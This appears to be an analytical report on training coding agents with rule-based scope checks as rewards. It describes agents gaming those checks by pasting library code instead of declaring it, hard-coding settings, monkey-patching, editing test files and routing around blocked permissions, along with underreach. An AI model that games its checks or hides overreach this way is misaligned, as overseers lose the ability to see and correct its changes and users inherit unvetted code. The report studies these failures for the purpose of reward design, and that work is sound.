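# Rule-based scope checks as reinforcement learning rewards for coding agents: how they are gamed and what they still achieve

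## Scope checks as training rewards for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. A user makes a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a crash that occurs when a date field is empty. The agent opens and edits files, runs shell commands and the project's tests, and returns a patch, which is the set of changes it made to the code.

A coding agent asked to fix a crash may also reformat a neighbouring module, add a date library to the project, or loosen a setting in the build configuration. The *scope* of a request is the set of changes it authorizes, stated or implied, and a change outside it is *overreach*. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 scenarios built on harmless requests. Its examples of such changes are deleting unrelated files, losing an old credentials backup, and rewriting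 configuration that the user never mentioned. The paper treats these actions as a problem of authorization, separate from lack of ability.

Developers can respond with a *scope check*, an automatic rule, such as "no new packages", that flags likely overreach in a code change. These rules take almost no compute and give the same result every time, which makes them attractive as a training signal, but they cover only the forms of overreach that developers anticipated. An agent that loses reward whenever a rule fires can recover it equally well by staying in scope or by overreaching in a form that the rule does not count. Overreach that shifts to an uncounted form is called *displaced overreach*.

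### How tests train an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts at tasks, so it needs tasks that a computer can grade. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), which describes one such training method, a task consists of a GitHub issue that reports a bug or requests a feature, a full snapshot of the repository, a container in which the code runs, and unit tests. Some tests check that the agent has resolved the issue, while regression tests check that whatever worked before still works. Developers often build these tasks from a project's history. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team takes a merged pull request, separates the fix from the accompanying tests, and returns the repository to its state before the fix. The task is valid only if the tests fail in that state and pass once the fix is restored.

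A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the agent at a task. When it ends, the tests run and determine the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares several rollouts on the same task. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for agents, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update then changes the model's weights to make the choices in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely.

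If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, which is a practical problem on hard tasks. *SETA* (2026), a project that builds training environments for terminal agents, drops such groups and replaces the binary reward with the fraction of tests passed plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them. The share of tasks on which rollouts differed enough to be useful rose from 49% to 86%.

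This scheme gives one score to the whole attempt, which, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out, does not separate a useful step, such as finding the faulty function, from a later edit that breaks the patch. Similarly, if the agent fixes the crash, also rewrites the neighbouring module, and passes the tests, the update makes both the fix and the rewrite more likely. Over many rollouts, the effect on the rewrite should average out, since attempts without it pass just as often, but the reward does not discourage the rewrite either.

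### What a passing test leaves open

Tests of this kind run on the final state of the repository, so they catch overreach only when it breaks tested behaviour. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case in astropy, a Python library for astronomy, where the issue asked for one new argument in the code that writes a certain table format. A 24-line patch that added the argument passed the hidden tests. A second agent setup wrote a 32-line patch that added the argument but also removed a stable class variable and added an unrequested method for reading tables. That patch failed. If the extra edits had not affected tested behaviour, both patches would have earned the same reward.

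Developers who care about more than passing tests add other terms to the reward. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls passing tests "necessary but not sufficient" for good training data, and describes a reward that also includes rule-based penalties for untidy behaviour such as leaving debugging files behind.

Scope is harder to put into a rule than tidiness, because extra changes are often legitimate. For example, an agent that renames a function must also edit every file that calls it. The audit rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has separate labels for the requested core of a change, its necessary collateral edits and scope expansion. Applying it requires judging what a reasonable user would expect the patch to contain, which a human or a language model can attempt but a short script cannot. A script could instead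 compare the patch with the one the project's own developers wrote, but this reference is imperfect. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark on production software for running AI models, cautions that correct alternatives may differ in scope from the reference without being worse. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that Claude Opus solved tasks with larger patches than the reference on one benchmark and smaller ones on another.

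### Three checks

The file check counts the files that a patch creates, changes or deletes outside an allowed set. That set might hold the files changed in the original human fix, or a list drawn up by the task's author. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a similar check in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents. They compare the repository before and after the agent's run and mark any file that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked to. They filter out cache files. Running a program can also change text files as a side effect, so they reviewed those cases by hand.

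The dependency check counts the entries a patch adds to the *dependency manifest*, the file that lists the external packages a project uses (such as `package.json` in JavaScript projects). It doesn't count a library whose source code the agent copies into the project, because copying adds no entry.

The configuration check counts edits to listed configuration files, such as build scripts, compiler settings and deployment files. It does not count settings that the agent hard-codes in ordinary source code.

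All three use only the patch. If an agent installs a package in its container without declaring it, the patch does not show the install. For package installs and changes to system configuration, Do and colleagues rely on a second language model that reads the execution logs.

### The reward, and the alternative of a gate

The simplest way to train on the three checks is to subtract them from the test reward:

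R = T − a·F − b·D − c·C

Here T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, F is the number of files changed outside the allowed set, D is the number of new packages in the manifest, and C is the number of edits to configuration files. The developer picks the weights a, b and c. This formula is a *penalty*. A *gate* instead sets the reward to T if F, D and C are all zero, and to 0 otherwise. With illustrative weights of a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the two compare as follows.

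| Outcome of the rollout | Reward with penalty | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, no check fires | 1.0 | 1 |
| Tests pass, one new package | 0.7 | 0 |
| Tests pass, one new package and two files outside the set | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tests fail, no check fires | 0 | 0 |
| Tests fail, one file outside the set | −0.1 | 0 |

Training favours adding a package despite the penalty b whenever the package raises the chance of passing by more than b. Suppose the agent solves a certain task 40% of the time with the packages already in the project and 80% of the time with a new one. If b is 0.3, its expected reward is 0.4 without the new package and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 with it, so training favours adding it. Any method that also passes 80% of the time but leaves all three counts at zero has an expected reward of 0.8, which is higher than both.

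The penalty also scores a failed attempt that made out-of-scope changes below one that changed nothing, so on tasks the agent rarely solves, the safest course is to do very little. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a method for training models to repair code with small edits, avoids this by penalizing edit size only for correct repairs, and only on tasks where the group of rollouts has reached a set accuracy.

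A gate sets the reward to zero when a patch fails the scope check, so a higher chance of passing the tests cannot make up for a violation. One stray file loses the whole reward, just as ten would, and if every rollout in a group either fails the tests or trips the gate, all the rewards are zero and the group provides no learning signal. A mistaken rule also does more damage as a gate than as a penalty. If a rule forbids new packages and the task needs one, every patch that declares it gets zero reward.

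Some rewards combine conditions with penalties. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) trains a terminal agent to answer questions about video and audio files. A correct answer earns the full base reward only if the agent worked with the media, made at least one tool call and did not try to escape its workspace. Penalties for broken tool calls and for ignoring the video or audio then reduce the reward.

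Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, published a reward very close in shape to the formula above, for a narrower job. Their small model merges a proposed edit into a single file, and its reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25·(wrong lines inside the target region) − 0.35·(unintended changes outside it))

with the second term counted in lines. One unintended line outside the region leaves 0.65, two leave 0.30 and three leave nothing, after which further damage costs nothing more. They weight side effects more heavily because they consider them the worse error. Their setting has an advantage that repository work lacks, though. Each example comes with a known correct output file, so the model cannot reach full reward without doing the job. A request to a coding agent has many acceptable answers, and the three counts describe only a few properties of them.

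Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, come closer to the agent setting. They rate each action on six dimensions of authority, including writing, reaching outside the environment, access to secrets and breadth of effect, and fix in advance how much of each a task needs. Their reward adds 0.60 for success and 0.20 for adequate evidence. Among other deductions, it subtracts 0.20 times a term based mainly on the authority used beyond what the task needs. The agent is therefore not penalised for writing to a file when the task requires it, much as a file in the allowed set does not count towards F.

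### Goodhart's law

A scope check is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart pressure* is the tendency of optimization to widen the gap between a proxy and what it stands for. The Qwen Team argues that every automatic grader for code, whether a test, a rubric or a learned judge, is a proxy for human intent, and that training pushes the agent towards the cases where the two differ. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a high reward without the behaviour that the reward was meant to encourage.

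*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a mild case, in which a rule-based bonus for suggestions with several edits raised the median number of edits from 1.33 to 1.41, while the acceptance rate and patch validity fell.

### Reporting, blocking and training

The Goodhart pressure on a rule depends on how the developer uses its output. When the rule is used only for reporting, the check runs on a finished patch and the result goes to a reviewer or into a table, as in the benchmark by Do and colleagues. The count in that benchmark may be crude, but the agents were not trained to optimise it.

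A rule used for blocking stops the change. For example, a tool refuses to write outside a directory, or a build server rejects a patch that touches the manifest. An agent can still get around a block within a single session. Tu and Tu, citing a stress test of the permission system in the coding agent Claude Code, note that an action equivalent to a blocked one may pass through a file edit or some other route the system does not check. But a refusal does not change the agent's weights, so the agent starts the next session with the same tendencies.

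In training, the check is part of the reward, so each update makes the agent slightly more likely to do whatever kept the tests passing and the counts low. This is the only use of the check that optimizes the agent against the rule itself. Tu and Tu's modest runs, on a model of 4 billion parameters, each produced 12,000 rollouts.

Blocking an action in the training environment can shape what an agent learns, much as a reward does. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, found agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. The system now withholds the tests until grading and reverts any edits to them. The reward has no term for test files, but editing them no longer earns the agent anything. Other ways to game the reward may remain. Developers can also run a check throughout training without including it in the reward. Such a *held-out check* only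 reports on the agent's behavior, and it can reveal changes that the rewarded checks miss.

### Where the evidence comes from

No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent on file, dependency and configuration checks together and then measured the overreach those checks miss, so the evidence is indirect. Analysis of the rules can identify which overreaching patches would pass them undetected, and theory can give the conditions under which optimizing a proxy does harm, but neither shows what a trained agent will do. Controlled experiments show this only for similar rewards. Developers' accounts of their own training runs come from the most realistic setting, but outsiders can seldom check them. Observation of agents in use shows how they treat packages, settings and scope, but not whether they learned that behaviour from a reward.

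Tu and Tu's experiment is the nearest parallel to the formula. Before training, the model completed its task while exceeding its authority in 4.56% of 2,896 test episodes; afterwards it did so in 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs and from synthetic tasks, and the auditing software that measured them also supplied the training penalty. ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark, tests whether an agent uses a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. The model's rate of excess there was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. It fell to 38.1% only after 400 further training steps, half of them on tasks in that benchmark's style. The initial training produced a large gain on the trained measure and almost none on an independent one, but the experiment did not look for displaced overreach and does not demonstrate it.

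## How a patch can pass every check and still overreach

A developer can find many gaps in a scope check without training a model, by comparing what the rule counts with what a patch can contain. Most of this section is reasoning of this kind, supported in places by experiments on how well the substitutes work.

### Unrelated changes inside an allowed file

The file check covers only paths, so it ignores what changes inside an allowed file. Suppose the agent has to fix the empty-date crash and `importer.py` is in the allowed set. The agent can rename every variable in that file, reorder its functions or add an export feature that nobody requested, and F stays at zero. In the astropy case, the unrequested method and the deleted class variable would not have raised F either if they had been in an allowed file.

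The agent can also use an allowed file to make changes that belong elsewhere. Suppose it wants different behaviour from a helper function in `dates.py`, which is outside the set. It can copy the helper into `importer.py` and alter the copy. In Python or JavaScript, it can also monkey-patch the helper, which means writing code in `importer.py` that replaces it while the program runs. Other parts of the program may then get the new behaviour although no line of `dates.py` has changed. Monkey-patching affects about as much of the program as a direct edit and is harder to trace, because a developer who opens `dates.py` reads code that no longer runs.

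The altered copy causes a more ordinary problem, because the project now has two versions of one function and a bug fix to one leaves the other unchanged. *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024), a study of copying across open-source software, cites earlier findings that inconsistent changes to duplicated code can make a program behave unpredictably. It adds that if someone forgets to change a name in the copy, the code can still compile with a hidden bug. Reviewers also take longer to read a diff that mixes a four-line fix with 200 lines of rearrangement, and they can more easily misjudge the fix.

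### Library code without a manifest entry

The dependency check relies on declared package names. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, used the same kind of measurement on about 40,000 pull requests. Their script finds the changed lines in manifest files, extracts package names and versions with text patterns written for each file format, and labels each change as an addition, a removal or a version update. They then check added and updated packages against a vulnerability database by name and version. Source code pasted into a patch has no declared name or version to extract, so the vulnerability lookup misses it too.

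Tools that block changes can have the same gap. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that refuses the write when an agent puts an outdated package version in the manifest, for instance one recalled from training data. The system reports the latest release, and the agent adapts. But an agent that pastes in a three-year-old copy of the same library declares no version, so the system has nothing to compare with the latest release.

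Instead of declaring a new package, the agent can copy the library's source from its installed location in the container or write a replacement from memory. It can also import a package installed only because another package needs it, which works until that other package drops it. The file check would flag a copied folder of source files, since each new file lies outside the allowed set. But with the illustrative weights of 0.1 per file and 0.3 per package, putting a library in one new file incurs a third of the penalty for declaring it, and pasting it into an allowed file incurs none.

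Many libraries fit into one file. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used language models to build 44 single-file Python modules that need only the standard library. Most are modelled on a popular package. All 44 pass the correctness tests, which compare a module's output with that of the original package. The median file is 31 KB. The simplest modules took about ten minutes and one to three rounds with the model, while the largest, such as HTTP clients, took over an hour and needed a person to settle the design first.

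In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) paired each of nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages with 20 repositories that used it. In each of the 180 pairs, an agent removed the package and wrote local code for the part the repository used. In 166 pairs, every test, build step and code-style check that had passed before still passed. Overall, 157 of 64,634 checks broke. Packages with a narrow job were the easiest to replace, and removing `nanoid`, which generates identifiers, or `zod`, which validates data, caused no failures. The general-purpose utility library `lodash` accounted for 104 of the 157 failures.

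If those checks had been the only reward, the agents could have done without the manifest entry in 92% of cases. A training task would probably be harder, because here the agents could run the repository's own checks, repair whatever failed, and consult existing code that already used the package correctly. They were also told to replace it, so the experiment measures how few tests fail because of the substitute, but not how often an agent would choose it unprompted.

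Tests also miss much of what the project loses. Singla and Davis stress that their checks cover only behaviour that each repository already exercises, so a replacement can drop edge cases that no test reaches. Ding and Stevens ran some of their modules against human-written test suites that the models had not used. The YAML parser passed 67 of 67 tests and the Markdown parser 80 of 110. A module for retrying failed operations passed only 7 of 36, which they attribute to a specification that left parameter names open. Several modules ran many times faster than the originals, but the pure-Python version of the AES cipher ran 300 to 17,000 times slower than the compiled package. Unless a test has a time limit, these differences in speed don't change the reward.

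Security updates are probably the largest loss. When a project declares a package, a scanner can match its version against published flaws, and the repair is often a one-line change. A pasted copy has no declared version to match, and Jahanshahi and colleagues note that a vulnerability can keep spreading through copies after the original project has fixed it. In the essay *Our Software Dependency Problem*, Cox (2019) recounts that a flaw in the web framework Apache Struts became public on 7 March 2017, and that someone had exploited it at the credit bureau Equifax by 10 March. Equifax had searched its systems for Struts but missed the vulnerable servers, and attackers later stole data on 148 million people. Its staff could at least search for a product name, which an unlabeled block of code in `importer.py` doesn't have.

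Ding and Stevens report that their modules have, "by construction", zero third-party packages, zero outside maintainers and zero known vulnerabilities. The first two are a real gain for code written from scratch. The third is zero only because nobody publishes vulnerability notices for a private module. A scanner would also report zero for a pasted copy of a library with a serious flaw.

Copying can also break a licence. Common open-source licences require copies to keep the copyright notice, and Jahanshahi and colleagues warn that this information may disappear when someone copies individual files. An agent that reproduces a library from memory may omit the notice and leave no sign that the code was copied.

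Writing new code instead of adding a dependency also makes the diff larger. Singla and Davis describe how, in their own work, they had Claude write a converter between two formats for mathematical notation instead of adopting an existing one. Claude wrote 1,400 lines of code and 1,500 lines of tests. They wanted that code and thought it was good, but a user who had asked for a crash fix would have to review all of it. A declared package would have added only a line or two to the manifest.

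### Settings moved into source code

The configuration check counts edits to listed files, but a program can also take settings from elsewhere. If a test fails because the service times out on a slow request after five seconds, raising the limit in `settings.yaml` adds one to C, but writing `timeout = 30` in the function that makes the request adds nothing. The agent can also put the new value in a default argument, or read it from an environment variable with a fallback of 30. For compiler and style settings, the substitute is usually a comment. Instead of loosening a rule in the project's TypeScript configuration, the agent can turn off type checking for a source file with a comment at the top.

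This mostly hurts the people who run the service, who can no longer change the value without editing the code and releasing a new version. `settings.yaml` may still list a five-second limit that no longer applies, so an operator who raises it to 60 during an outage would see no effect and might spend time finding out why. Committing a password or access key to source is worse, because it stays in the project's history after someone deletes it.

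It is also hard to decide which files count as configuration, because one file often has several uses. In JavaScript projects, `package.json` lists the packages and can also hold settings for the test runner, the style checker and the build. If it is left off the configuration list, an agent can change those settings without adding a package, and neither D nor C changes. If it is on the list, the agent is penalized twice for declaring a package, which makes pasting code more attractive.

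No published study appears to have measured how often agents hard-code a setting to avoid a rule, so the claim that overreach is displaced in this way is based only on reasoning.

### A worked example

A user asks an agent to fix a nightly import job that crashes when a date in a customer's file is empty. The allowed set contains `importer.py`, and each violation lowers the reward by 0.3 (the numbers in this example are invented). The file check skips the manifest and the configuration files, which have their own checks.

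The agent can write one of three patches. An in-scope fix that handles empty dates in the existing code passes the hidden tests 60% of the time, because the tests also include awkward date formats. A patch that adds a date library to the manifest and changes the default time zone in the configuration passes 90% of the time, with two violations. A patch that pastes the library's parser into `importer.py` and writes the time zone there as a constant passes 88% of the time, with no violations. The table gives the expected reward of each patch.

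| Patch | Pass rate | No checks | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.6 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope fix | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New package and edited configuration | 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Pasted library and hard-coded setting | 88% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Without checks, training favours the declared package. With any penalty above 0.01 per violation, it favours the pasted library, whose pass rate is only two percentage points lower. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because the pasted version has no violations. If pasting were impossible, any penalty above 0.15 would make the in-scope fix the best remaining option. To make the in-scope fix win while pasting is possible, the developer has to lower the reward of the pasted version itself, for example with a detector that catches copied code often enough.

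The in-scope fix and the pasted library both earn a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, so the pasted library becomes more common only because it passes more often. Suppose the agent starts with the in-scope fix in 60% of its attempts, the declared package in 35% and the pasted library in 5%. The average reward is then about 0.51. The in-scope fix averages 0.60 and the pasted library 0.88, so both become more common while the declared package disappears. During this period, a developer would see the violation counts fall and the agent stay in scope more often. Once the declared package has gone, the average lies between 0.60 and 0.88. The in-scope fix is now below average, and the pasted library gradually replaces it while all three violation counts stay at zero.

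The example depends on the pasted version passing more often than the in-scope fix. If it passed 55% of the time, training would favor the in-scope fix and the checks would have worked. The agent must also sometimes try pasting, because training can only reinforce what appears in a rollout. If the agent pastes a library in one attempt out of a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain such an attempt, and the shift toward pasting may never start. How often developers would see this also depends on how often agents try to use a new package. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests add one.

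The same reasoning suggests that the checks should work well against overreach that doesn't help the agent pass the tests, such as reformatting a neighbouring module or deleting a file that looks unused. An agent that loses reward for these changes has no reason to find another way to make them. Some of the habit may persist inside allowed files, where the checks don't penalize it, but the reward doesn't encourage it there. Overreach that helps the agent pass is the most likely to shift to places the checks don't cover.

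### Vendoring as a respected practice

Many experienced developers would object to treating a pasted library as overreach, as the discussion above does. Cox writes that if a project needs only a tiny fraction of a package, copying that part may be simplest, and he quotes a Go community proverb: "A little copying is better than a little dependency." He gives the example of `escape-string-regexp`, a single function of about eight lines. In npm, the JavaScript registry, 30% of packages depended on it directly or indirectly. In 2016 the developer of a similarly small package, `left-pad`, deleted it from the registry and broke the builds of most users of Node.js, the platform that npm serves.

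The programmer Armin Ronacher makes the same case from his own experience. A small package for finding the size of a terminal window has had 26 releases, while a version he put into one of his projects ten years ago still works without an update.

Large organizations vendor on purpose. Ding and Stevens point to Google, which keeps third-party code in a separate area of its own source tree, allows only one version of each project at a time, and expects the teams that use the code to spend time on upgrades. Linux distributions tend to keep dependencies separate. Fedora's guidelines make this the default for Go packages but accept that it "can be reasonable to build from bundled dependencies". The Linux news site LWN reported that one Fedora maintainer had proposed reversing the default because separating the dependencies had become too much work. Whether vendoring is appropriate depends more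 on a project's policy than on any general rule.

Copying is also very common. Jahanshahi and colleagues traced identical files across 108 million open-source projects and found that 80% contained at least one file that had appeared earlier in another project. They counted only exact copies of whole files, so the figure leaves out slightly modified copies. Many of the copied files are images and other binary files, though, so 80% is not the share of projects that vendor libraries. In JavaScript, the rate of copying fell more steeply from about 2010, when npm appeared, and levelled off in mid-2013. They offer this only as an illustration that needs further study, but it fits the idea that developers copy less when declaring a package becomes easier. A penalty on new manifest entries makes declaring a package less rewarding for the agent, which would push it towards copying.

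Copying code can be acceptable, and a penalty on new dependencies sometimes produces a better patch. Most reviewers would be pleased if it led an agent to write eight lines of its own instead of adding a package. The agent overreaches when it copies a library into the repository unasked because declaring the dependency would have lowered its reward. Cox's conditions for copying are that the project needs only a small part of the library, the legal notices stay in place, and whoever copies the code takes on its bug fixes and maintenance. An agent cannot meet the last condition because its work ends with the patch. The maintenance falls to a user who never agreed to it and may not know that the code came from a library.

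A diff doesn't show the intention behind a patch, but a reviewer only needs to know whether the request authorized the change. Adding a package that nobody requested exceeds the request whether the agent declares it as a dependency or pastes in its code. The declared package is easier for the user to notice and refuse, because the new line in the manifest is short and names the package, while 900 pasted lines look like part of the fix. A check that leads the agent to paste the code instead of declaring the package therefore makes the overreach harder to catch.

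### Doing too little

A check can also push the agent into *underreach*, where it leaves out a change that the request needs because the change would reduce its reward. In the import job, for example, the crash might come from a helper in `dates.py`, which is outside the allowed set and serves three other jobs. Using invented numbers again, correcting the helper passes the tests 90% of the time but incurs a 0.30 penalty for one violation, so the expected reward is 0.60. Catching the error in `importer.py` and skipping the affected rows passes 75% of the time with no penalty, so the expected reward is 0.75. Training therefore favours the workaround, and the other three jobs keep crashing. Without the check, training would have favoured correcting the helper, with an expected reward of 0.90 against 0.75.

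In this case a larger penalty does harm. At 0.6 per violation, the proper repair is worth 0.30, half as much as before, while the workaround still earns 0.75. A developer who responds to pasted libraries by raising every weight would make the workaround more attractive relative to the proper repair, without penalizing the pasted code.

The allowed set can leave out files that a good patch would change. A set taken from the original human fix leaves out the right file whenever the developers patched the symptom and the agent has found the cause. A task author who writes the list by hand has to foresee every file that a good solution might change. A narrow set can also discourage an agent from adding a test for its fix, because a new test file falls outside the set and earns no reward from the hidden tests.

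DepDec-Bench, a benchmark proposed by Singla and colleagues, includes a task to fix signature verification on incoming web requests, which needs a capability that the repository lacks. The right patch calls an approved cryptography library, and the benchmark's scoring treats home-made cryptography as unsafe. A reward that penalizes each new package discourages the right patch. If the agent's own implementation passes the tests nearly as often as the library would, the penalty gives the unsafe version the higher expected reward. The benchmark avoids this problem by giving each task its own rule, which works for a carefully written set of tasks but is harder to do for the thousands that a training run uses.

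Version updates raise a similar problem. The dependency check counts new packages, so moving an existing package to a safe release incurs no penalty under D. But if the configuration list also covers the manifest, the same update counts as a configuration edit. An agent asked to fix a vulnerability then has a reason to work around it in its own code and leave the unsafe version in place.

### A rule writer's list of substitutes

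A developer who notices a substitute can ban it, and then ban the next one. Singla and colleagues did this on a small scale. In one of their tasks, an agent must fix failing date-parsing tests under the policy "No new dependencies". The right patch uses a suitable library already in the project. A patch fails if it adds another parsing package or rewrites the parsing logic locally, though the policy alone would have allowed the local rewrite. To credit reuse, the benchmark requires evidence that the existing library was in use while the tests ran, because the patch text alone is not enough to show this.

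*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a product description, an interface definition and an empty directory, and asks for a complete working repository. Its 17 tasks derive from real open-source projects, including parsers, a command-line framework and a tool for storing large files under version control, so the easiest way to pass the hidden tests would be to obtain the original project. The rule against this has to cover several ways of doing it, and every agent receives the instruction "Do not download, clone, vendor, copy, or install an existing upstream implementation". If the rule named only installing, an agent could still clone the repository, and if it named only downloading and installing, an agent could still copy source already on the machine.

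An agent can use an implementation that comes bundled with the language runtime or its tools without downloading, cloning, vendoring, copying or installing anything. A second instruction forbids the agent to rely on such an implementation, either as a dependency or as an oracle, meaning a reference against which it checks its own output. For example, one of the tasks is to build a parser for the TOML file format, and Python has included one since version 3.11. While validating the tasks, Yang and colleagues found that one toolchain did contain the upstream implementation and that a list of banned packages lacked an entry.

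Technical measures enforce part of the list. The agent's environment has no access to code-hosting sites, and its package managers refuse to install the original project. After submission, a scan rejects imports of the upstream implementation, and the hidden tests then run in a fresh container without a network connection. That container keeps the agent's working directory but drops anything installed globally, so the solution can't depend on undeclared packages outside the directory. The scan looks for banned package and import names, so it would probably miss the original source if an agent pasted it under a new module name.

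None of these measures addresses code that the model remembers. Yang and colleagues replace project and author names with neutral ones but acknowledge that a model may still recognize the project and recall its code. They also chose the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that very likely appear in training data.

Zero2Repo can ban copying outright because copying the original would defeat the purpose of the test. It still allows general-purpose libraries, so someone has to decide whether a library counts as a general tool or as part of the product. A scope check for everyday work cannot ban all copying without forbidding the practice that Cox recommends. It would need separate rules for monkey-patching, duplicated helpers, default arguments and comments that switch off warnings, with variations for each programming language. After each ban, the agent can still switch to the closest route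 that the list omits, which alignment researchers call the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

Yang and colleagues also offer their tasks as reinforcement learning environments, with the hidden tests as the reward. Training on them would reward an agent for using any route the list misses, and a model that can reproduce a project's source from memory already has such a route.

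## What theory predicts when a rule is optimized

The import-job example shows how training could displace overreach, but its pass rates are made up. Several theories give more general conditions under which optimizing an incomplete measure does harm, some with proofs and others with examples. None of the proofs covers scope checks on code, so applying any of them to a coding agent requires extra assumptions.

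### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes a search that has settled on some option X. The designer dislikes X and penalizes it. Whatever made X score well still counts, so the search may move to the option that most resembles X without triggering the penalty. If X is declaring a date library as a dependency, one such option is pasting in a copy of the library, which parses the same dates.

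Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give people heroin, and its programmers penalize that. It then turns to cocaine, to researching a drug missing from the programmers' list, to paying humans to administer heroin, and later to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. It behaves well after some of the patches, but the problem returns when it can consider more options. The same scope check could likewise work for one model and fail for a more capable successor.

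The argument applies only when some process searches for high-scoring options and the designer can neither list all the close neighbours of the banned option nor describe exactly what is valuable. The problem does not arise in tic-tac-toe, which is simple enough that a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role. In software, many different programs do the same job, and developers have no formula for which changes a user would accept.

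Reinforcement learning is a weaker search than the argument suggests, though. GRPO reinforces whatever scored well among the attempts the agent made, so the agent may learn a substitute quite different from the banned option X, rather than the nearest one, or find no substitute.

Developers have built rewards for coding agents that come close to a goal minus ad hoc penalties, such as the KAT-Coder-V2.5 reward. One commenter on the article doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize such an objective, because the design looked "totally doomed".

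Some alignment researchers have replied that a system could learn from the patches instead of taking each one literally. If developers ban new manifest entries, then pasted libraries, then imports of packages installed only because another package needs them, an agent might infer from all three bans that it shouldn't bring in outside code without asking. Whether a system would infer much broader limits from such examples is an open question. The idea should work best when the intended rule is simpler than the literal one, but "add no lines to the manifest" is already very simple.

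Training on the check's output also works against this inference. An agent that pastes in a library's code and passes the tests gets the full reward, which pushes it away from the broader rule. Developers who want the agent to generalize would probably have to present the bans as examples of that rule, in its instructions or through a learned judge, instead of only as a score. The penalties might still make the agent more cautious in general before it ever tries pasting, but only an experiment could show how much.

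### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. It models a regulator who cannot act on the true goal directly and therefore permits only states in which a measure reaches a threshold. Its examples come from areas such as teaching and wind power, so the comparisons with scope checks here are analogies.

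*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. For a scope check, suppose that out of 100 patches, 60 are in scope, 30 contain overreach that the checks count, and 10 contain overreach that they miss. If a developer keeps only the patches with zero counts, 70 remain, and 10 of them still overreach. The overreach rate falls from 40% to 14%, although the checks count none in the remaining patches. A developer who knows the error rate can allow for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat.

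How bad the errors get depends on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a random gap. If the gap follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. If the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme gaps are common enough that, among the highest-scoring cases, higher scores go with worse results. Overreach that the rule doesn't count might have such a tail, since most patches contain none and a few contain an entire library, but nobody appears to have measured it.

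*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In ordinary patches, the number of files changed outside the allowed set probably tracks how far the patch strays from the request. After heavy training to keep that number at zero, the typical patch may put all its changes into a single allowed file, and the number is then a poor measure of how far the patch strays. This is hard to foresee because the developer chose the check by looking at ordinary patches.

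*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when training pushes too hard on a learned reward, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. The configuration check has a similar weakness. If a developer makes all configuration files read-only, C is always zero, whether the agent left the settings alone or wrote new values into the source code.

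*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their model, the agent finds another cause of the measure, one that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure, and changes that cause. The dependency check fits this model well. Before training, an agent that wanted a library almost always declared it, so the way library code entered a project hardly varied. The reward gives the agent a reason to bring in library code in other ways. The model applies even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

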